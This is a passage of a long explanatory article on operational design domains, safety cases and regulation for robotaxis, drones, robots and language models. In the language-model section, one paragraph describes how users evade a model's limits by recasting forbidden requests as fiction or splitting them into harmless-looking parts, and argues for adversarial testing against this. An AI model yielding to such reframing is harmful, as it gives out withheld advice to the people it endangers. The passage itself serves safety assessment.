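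The flag state, or an organisation it recognises, certifies the ship, and every remote operations centre needs a certificate for each ship it controls. A human master remains responsible even when nobody is on board and should have the means to intervene. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the approval. This seems wise, because the operator then has less time for the first ship, even if sea conditions have not changed. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests from so many cars at once.

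### Drones

Many drone operators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method that defines an operational volume in the air. The drone normally stays in an inner part called the flight geography. A contingency volume surrounds this. The drone may enter it if something goes wrong, but must then turn back. If the drone leaves the contingency volume, the operator must end the flight. A buffer on the ground covers the area where the drone might fall.

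The width of the contingency volume depends on how quickly the drone can stop. A drone that flies at 15 m/s, takes two seconds to respond and slows at 3 m/s² travels about 68 metres beyond the inner boundary, so a 50-metre contingency volume would be too narrow. The layers build response time into the limit, which an ODD with a single sharp boundary does not do. They work well because satellite positioning can measure the drone's distance from the boundary. Fog has no clear boundary to measure, so operators have to set weather limits separately.

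### An ODD for a warehouse robot

Makers of industrial machines start from the intended use. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, requires them to determine the limits of a machine's use, space and lifetime, and to consider foreseeable misuse. ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, treats working safely beside people as a property of the application rather than the robot. For example, a slow, padded robot arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

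In *Defining the operating environment*, Hawkins bases a road vehicle's limits on what it can perceive and what it can do reliably. The same approach works for a wheeled robot that carries boxes from warehouse shelves to packing benches. The robot's ODD below uses invented numbers and, like the robotaxi's, is restrictive by default.

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Dry, level concrete; gaps up to 10 mm | Wet or oily floors, ramps, loose packaging |
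| Lighting | 100–2,000 lux | Darker aisles, direct sun through open doors |
| Payload | Closed boxes up to 40 kg in total | Heavier or overhanging loads, open liquids |
| People | Trained staff on foot | Visitors, children |
| Human proximity | Up to 1.5 m/s with nobody within 4 m; up to 0.5 m/s with nobody within 1.5 m | Any driving with someone within 1.5 m |

The proximity limits depend on how quickly the robot can stop. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes with a force of 120 newtons. With a 40 kg load it slows at 1.2 m/s², so from 1.5 m/s it takes 1.55 seconds and 1.4 metres to stop. Someone walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 2.5 metres in that time, so the robot needs 3.9 metres of separation to stop before they meet. Without a load, 2.7 metres would be enough. On an oily floor where the loaded robot could slow at only 0.6 m/s², it would need almost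 7 metres.

The robot can weigh its load, but it may notice oil only when its wheels slip. Staff therefore have to report spills and close the aisle, much as the town warns the robotaxi about deep water. The robot needs at least these two competencies:

| | Passing a blind corner | Moving a box onto a bench |
|---|---|---|
| **ODD conditions** | 40 kg load, dry floor, 100 lux | 40 kg box, bench with rollers, worker beside it |
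| **Trigger** | Shelving hides the next aisle | The robot has docked at the correct bench |
| **Behaviour** | Slows to 0.5 m/s before the corner; stops if anyone is within 1.5 m | Pushes the box across; stops if the force reaches 60 newtons |
| **Pass criteria** | Has stopped before a dummy moving at 1.6 m/s reaches it; passes an empty corner within 10 seconds | The whole box is on the bench within 15 seconds; a force gauge in place of a hand never records more than 80 newtons |

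Testing the robot at the corner is much easier than testing a robotaxi. Staff could run the dummy test 300 times in a few days, and if the robot passed every time, they could claim with 95% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of such encounters. They can also change the building, such as by moving the shelves back from the corner, whereas a robotaxi company can seldom change a street.

### Why general-purpose robots are harder

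A car can treat almost any contact as a failure, but a robot moving the box has to touch it, so it must distinguish intended contact from harmful contact. On rollers, pushing a 40 kg box takes about 20 newtons, so a 60-newton limit lets the robot work and still stops it when it presses on a hand. On a bare bench with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the same box needs about 118 newtons, and the robot could no longer use force alone to tell a trapped hand from a heavy box.

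A general-purpose robot's tasks vary, as do the places where it works. In one hour, its owner may ask it to clear a table, feed a cat and fold a shirt. A household with 200 tasks, 500 kinds of object and ten rooms has a million combinations, not counting differences in lighting. Many of these combinations make no sense, but someone has to decide which, and the owner can add new tasks at any time.

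Traffic law also helps robotaxi makers a great deal. It specifies who goes first at a junction, so engineers have a starting point for the competency and other drivers know roughly what to expect. No comparable law specifies how a household robot should hand someone a knife or whether a half-full glass is ready for the sink. Makers of household robots have to write these criteria themselves, and some of them depend on the owner.

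Even stopping is harder for a robot, because one holding a pan of hot oil should not stop moving beside a child, and a two-legged one falls over if its motors lose power. By 2025 an ISO group was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The draft addresses the danger of falling, but not the variety of tasks. For now, the most practical solution is probably to approve one task at a time, such as folding clothes on a table with nobody within reach, and to have the robot refuse all others.

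### Khlaaf's proposal for AI systems in general

A language model, a program that answers written requests, has no arms, but its tasks vary even more. The same model may translate a contract in the morning and explain a rash in the afternoon. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that evaluating the risks of such a model is intractable without a defined operating envelope, because it has too many applications. She proposes an ODD for AI systems with five categories:

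- the application, such as law or human health
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the model processes
- the part of the system where a hazard arises, such as the training data or the interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, race and disability
- assets, such as data, equipment and money

Assessors choose an application, work through all the categories and record each hazard with its severity and likelihood. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin cancer classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin because its training data did not represent those patients properly. She calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

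Khlaaf is right to insist on separate assessments. A claim that a model is 95% reliable across translation and medicine has the same flaw as a car's failure rate averaged over dry and flooded streets. However, her categories are more useful for finding hazards than for drawing a boundary. A carmaker can exclude snow from an ODD, but a clinic can hardly exclude patients with darker skin, so it needs a better classifier.

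A boundary can work well for a narrow use. Suppose a hospital uses a language model only to summarise discharge letters. The ODD permits English letters about adults, up to five pages long, and excludes advice on treatment. The hospital can check the language, age and length automatically, and give staff an interface that accepts letters but has no box for questions. Khlaaf's paper does not cover estimating likelihood, but it is feasible here. If doctors check 3,000 typical summaries and find no serious omissions, they can claim with 95% confidence that the rate of serious omissions is at most one in 1,000. Engineers can also run the same letters through every new version of the model, which is much easier than repeating 3,000 driving manoeuvres on the road.

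The comparison with roads weakens when the hospital adds a box for questions, because no scale measures how far a question lies from the ones engineers tested. Rain intensity can be measured in millimetres per hour, and its effect on braking is fairly predictable. Changing one word in a question about a drug dose, from "adult" to "child", may make a correct answer dangerous. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) note that an operating domain is based on human understanding of how conditions vary, but a model may be sensitive to differences people would never think to list, such as the order of two paragraphs.

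Unlike fog, users can also try to cross the boundary on purpose. Someone who wants forbidden advice can rephrase the question as fiction or split it into parts that look harmless. The failure rate on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how often such a person would succeed. Makers would need separate tests in which people try to get around the boundary, and would have to repeat them as the tricks change.

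A language model at the edge of its domain can decline to answer, which may be unhelpful but is usually safer than a car stopping in traffic. This advantage shrinks when the model acts on its own. If it stops halfway through moving patient records between databases, some records may be missing from both, so the hospital needs a tested way to undo or finish the transfer, just as a ship needs a fallback state.

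## How regulators and safety cases use domains and competencies

A robotaxi company usually has to convince a public authority that its cars are safe enough in their ODD. The authority did not build the cars and cannot repeat millions of miles of driving. The company can argue from its own evidence in a safety case, or the authority can set fixed tests that every company's cars must pass. Most existing rules combine the two approaches, in very different proportions.

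### One branch of a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a stated ODD, for instance that the small-town robotaxi is at least as safe there as a competent and careful human driver. The makers divide this claim into narrower claims about each competency, and then about the hazards that arise when the car performs it. They stop when a test or an operating record can support each claim directly.

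UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should cover. It lists hazards, conditions and common mistakes in arguments, but no road tests or pass marks. Makers must address each item or justify leaving it out, and an independent assessor then reviews the safety case. Makers also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show, once the vehicle is in service, that a claim in the safety case is wrong.

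In the left turn in moderate rain, one hazard is an oncoming vehicle that is too close. Suppose the makers allow this hazard to cause at most one injury crash per 100 million miles, and the robotaxi makes such a turn once every 200 miles. That is 500,000 turns per 100 million miles, so at most one turn in 500,000 may injure someone. Suppose also that simulations put the chance of an injury at one in 100 when the car accepts too short a gap, because oncoming drivers usually brake. The car may then accept too short a gap at most once in 5,000 turns. This branch of the safety case needs at least four claims:

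| Claim | Evidence before release | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises moderate rain and applies its 7.7-second threshold | Track runs with gaps of about 7 seconds in measured rain | Differences between the car's rain estimate and the town's gauges |
| It detects oncoming vehicles at 140 metres in that rain | Detection distances measured on a track | Distance at which it first detects each oncoming vehicle |
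| It accepts too short a gap at most once in 5,000 turns | 15,000 supervised turns without this mistake | Number of accepted gaps below the threshold |
| It does not make the turn in rain above 7.6 mm/h | Tests at the ODD's limit and beyond it | Number of turns in heavier rain |

The 15,000 turns come from the 3/n bound. If each car made ten such turns per rainy day, 30 cars would need 50 rainy days. The number of turns required depends on the simulated injury risk. If one in 20 short gaps led to an injury, the car could accept a short gap only once in 25,000 turns, and the makers would need 75,000 clean turns. An assessor should therefore check the injury risk before relying heavily on the driving record.

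The assessor should also look for facts that would undermine a claim. If every oncoming vehicle in the track tests had its headlights on, the 140 metres may not apply to a car with its headlights off, and the makers could check this in one wet evening.

Once the cars are in service, monitoring tests the argument. Suppose the fleet makes 5,000 of these turns and accepts three gaps that are too short. At the highest rate the claim allows, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more such errors in 5,000 turns. This result does not refute the claim, but the makers should investigate and could route the cars around the turn in rain until they finish.

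### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The UN's forum adopted two related texts in June 2026 because countries regulate vehicles under two agreements. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which an authority approves a vehicle type and other countries recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

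Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, although UN News (2026) had reported in June that it should take effect in about a month. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to governments on 30 July, giving them six months to object, so the regulation will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's parties object. Individual countries can also decline to apply it.

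The GTR creates no duties for manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt all or part of the GTR, and give its reasons in writing if it cannot. The United States voted for the GTR but has not made it American law. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the draft GTR and has more detailed provisions.

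Regulation No. 185 covers vehicles from light quadricycles to buses and heavy lorries. Both texts apply from Level 3 upwards (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers need a safety management system (documented procedures for finding and controlling risks) and a safety case showing that the ADS can safely perform the entire driving task. They support the case with simulation, track tests and road tests, and continue to monitor vehicles after release. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks.

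The safety case has to show that the ADS is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance treats this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, taking national differences into account, and no approach is presumed better than another. For example, one manufacturer might use a mathematical model of an attentive driver's reactions, and another might use crash records.

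A standard based on all drivers' crash records would be too low. Suppose people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones drive 10% of the miles but account for 40% of injury crashes. If the average rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, the rate for the other, more careful drivers is 0.6 × 3.77/0.9, or about 2.5. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful drivers. Because manufacturers can choose different comparisons, two approved cars may have met quite different standards.

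Each vehicle needs a data storage system that records safety-relevant information for monitoring. A European Commission paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators give much earlier warnings because they occur more often. In the left-turn example, the makers would expect about 100 too-short gaps for every injury crash.

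A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 without matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions without matching requirements. Authorities may also have to handle their first applications while the guidance is still in draft. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that some countries wanted the guidance sooner, while others feared that a new timetable would disrupt national consultations.

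Another British paper considers approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, so that a supplier could sell one system to several carmakers without repeating every assessment. It still proposes validation in vehicles, which is necessary because ODD limits and competencies depend on the vehicle's brakes, acceleration and length.

### Type approval in the European Union

The European Union's own rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, define an ODD almost exactly as J3016 does. In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) changed several of the regulation's definitions, partly so that countries could interpret and apply them consistently. The category for automated valet parking now refers to parking within an ODD, instead of the predefined parking facilities in the 2022 text.

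Manufacturers must show that the ADS will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement could catch a recurrent failure hidden by a good average. The hypothetical fleet that kept crashing in one kind of flood would easily meet the overall target, and it would fail the scenario target only if someone had listed that kind of flood as a scenario.

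The manufacturer still has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle is safely controlled in conditions inside the ODD that nobody tested. The tests must also confirm that the vehicle does not disrupt traffic, for instance by stopping in its lane too often. Approval therefore covers safety and part of what passengers would call reliability.

*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives voluntary guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre on how authorities should test. The manufacturer carries out most of the tests. The authority agrees the combinations of speeds, targets and other parameters, and chooses which tests to conduct or witness. It must conduct or witness some physical tests, but decides how many.

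Spot checks can easily miss errors. Suppose ten of a manufacturer's 200 submitted test results are wrong. An authority that repeats ten tests at random has a 59% chance of missing every error, and it would have to repeat about 50 to reduce that chance to 5%. It can improve its chance of finding one by choosing tests close to a limit, such as a left turn with a gap just under the threshold.

Manufacturers have some freedom in how they define the ODD, but their evidence has to show compliance in the specific locations it includes. If they add a location, the authority has to amend the approval and may need more tests. Once the authority has approved a location, further verification there should be unnecessary. Manufacturers also need evidence that the vehicle follows the traffic rules of every member state in the ODD, although the authority does not have to test it in each state.

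National and local authorities still decide whether a transport service may operate. The hill town, for example, could ask its shuttle operator how the service will cope with river fog, without repeating the vehicle approval. Ciuffo and colleagues encourage manufacturers, operators and authorities to discuss such local conditions early.

### Federal plans and California's permits

The United States is trying to write fixed tests. On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a federal standard has to be practicable and use objective terms. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, says in Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) that a manufacturer should "know with certainty whether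 or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

In the Department of Transportation's July 2026 agenda, NHTSA expects to identify behavioural competencies that need "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. The tests would also address the areas where the ADS would be the sole driver, and the agency would choose metrics to predict and track the safety outcomes of each competency. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which quotes the agenda, notes that no proposed rule is imminent and doubts that a final one will come under the current administration. Morrison aims to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029.

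To speed up the work, NHTSA is funding A2SCEND, a three-year, $5 million consortium with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International. A2SCEND will gather data and bring experts together to help create the standard. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced the partnership in July 2026. Three years from then is mid-2029, so the consortium would have to deliver its main results early to meet Morrison's target.

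NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance from 2017. On 31 July 2026, it opened a docket for public comments, and it plans to release drafts chapter by chapter, as its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* explains. Possible chapters include behavioural competencies, safety cases and work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027, so manufacturers do not yet have a final federal list of competencies to use.

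Vehicles that do not meet existing federal standards, such as some without a steering wheel, need an exemption, and NHTSA can now tie the conditions of that exemption to the ODD. It used to fix the conditions for the vehicle's whole life, but now it can allow only a small, low-speed operation at first and change the conditions as the ODD grows. It has granted Zoox an exemption under this approach for up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

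California, which revised its rules in April 2026, makes the ODD part of the permit. Under the deployment rules it introduced in 2018, a manufacturer must declare the ODD, certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it, and get approval before changing it. Waymo's approved map of November 2025 came from this process. The Department of Motor Vehicles can also narrow where a company operates, as it did a year later when it barred Waymo from freeways. This power is useful because a regulator that could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate to act on a failure that happens only on freeways.

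Federal officials hope that a national standard will replace the current mix of state rules. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* reports that Congress has not yet decided how far federal law should override state and local rules. If federal law overrode permits like California's, someone other than the state would have to decide whether a car that had passed the national tests was ready for a particular city.

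### Fixed tests or safety cases

A small authority such as a town council can run a fixed test and compare two robotaxis directly, even if it lacks the expertise to judge a thousand-page safety case. However, manufacturers may design for the test, for instance by tuning the car to the few gaps in traffic used in an official left turn. The authority could publish a range of gaps and choose the exact one on the day. Manufacturers would still know the requirement, but tuning the car to a few specific gaps would no longer work.

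Fixed tests are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Suppose a car has to pass the same test five times in a row. A car that fails once in 50 attempts still passes about 90% of the time, and one that fails once in 1,000 attempts passes 99.5% of the time. A car that meets the required failure rate can also fail a test by chance, which limits how much certainty Morrison can offer manufacturers.

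A safety case can cover rare failures, unusual domains and hazards that no standard test includes, but its quality depends on the people who write and assess it. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was already safe. A robotaxi company with millions of incident-free miles could easily make the same mistake and assume that its cars are safe in conditions where they have seldom driven.

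Safety cases are also hard for outsiders to check. Under the EU rules, manufacturers keep confidential analysis at their own premises, where the authority can inspect it but competitors and the public cannot. Independent assessment helps, but an assessor whom the manufacturer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. In 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme with independent assessments, but has since withdrawn it.

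Manufacturers can avoid some fixed tests by changing the ODD. Under the EU rules, a listed scenario does not apply if it lies outside the vehicle's ODD. This is reasonable for snow if the car stays out of it, but no company can reliably keep its cars away from ambulances, police officers or people in the road. Regulators should therefore require some competencies in every ODD on public roads.

Regulators should probably use a short set of fixed tests for those competencies, then require a safety case for everything else. They should not approve a car that drives past a stopped school bus in a fair test, however well its safety case is argued. Passing the tests is only a minimum, and the car's makers still have to show how often it would fail in ordinary service.

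### End-to-end driving models

Both approaches face a difficulty with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model performs the whole driving task, from perception to decisions. Japan raised this in a paper to the UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan credits these systems with flexible responses and lower deployment costs, because they depend less on detailed maps, but warns that authorities have limited insight into their decisions and that failures are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need specific requirements, and then consider amendments.

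In the left-turn safety case, if the car has separate components, engineers can measure the detection distance, read the gap threshold in the software and test the rain estimate. NHTSA (2026) similarly separates driving into perception, planning and control in its research. An end-to-end model may have no explicit threshold or rain estimate to inspect. Some end-to-end models also output a list of detected objects, but they may not use it to choose a path, so an accurate list is weak evidence that the car will turn safely.

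Engineers can still measure the model's behaviour from outside. In simulation, they could move the oncoming car closer in small steps and record when the robotaxi stops accepting the gap. Repeating this at different rain intensities would give an approximate threshold for each. But the model works from raw sensor data, so the simulator has to reproduce glare, spray and reflections well enough for the results to apply on real roads.

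Updates are harder to deal with. If a new version of a conventional system changes only the parking software, its makers can argue that the left turn is unaffected, but retraining an end-to-end model can change every behaviour at once. Makers who retrained the model every six weeks would replace each version before the 30 cars could complete their 15,000 turns, even if it rained every day.

A Dutch presentation to another UN group in October 2026 proposes to regulate AI through the manufacturer's procedures for data, training, testing and changes, so that manufacturers would not need new approval after each model update. Good procedures would help, but Waymo's August 2025 release made its cars behave worse around school buses, and a regulator could not have detected that from the procedures alone. A fixed test works the same way whether the car uses one model or twenty components. Regulators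 could therefore require manufacturers to repeat the school-bus test, the left turn and a few dozen others after every update, before the new version carries passengers.
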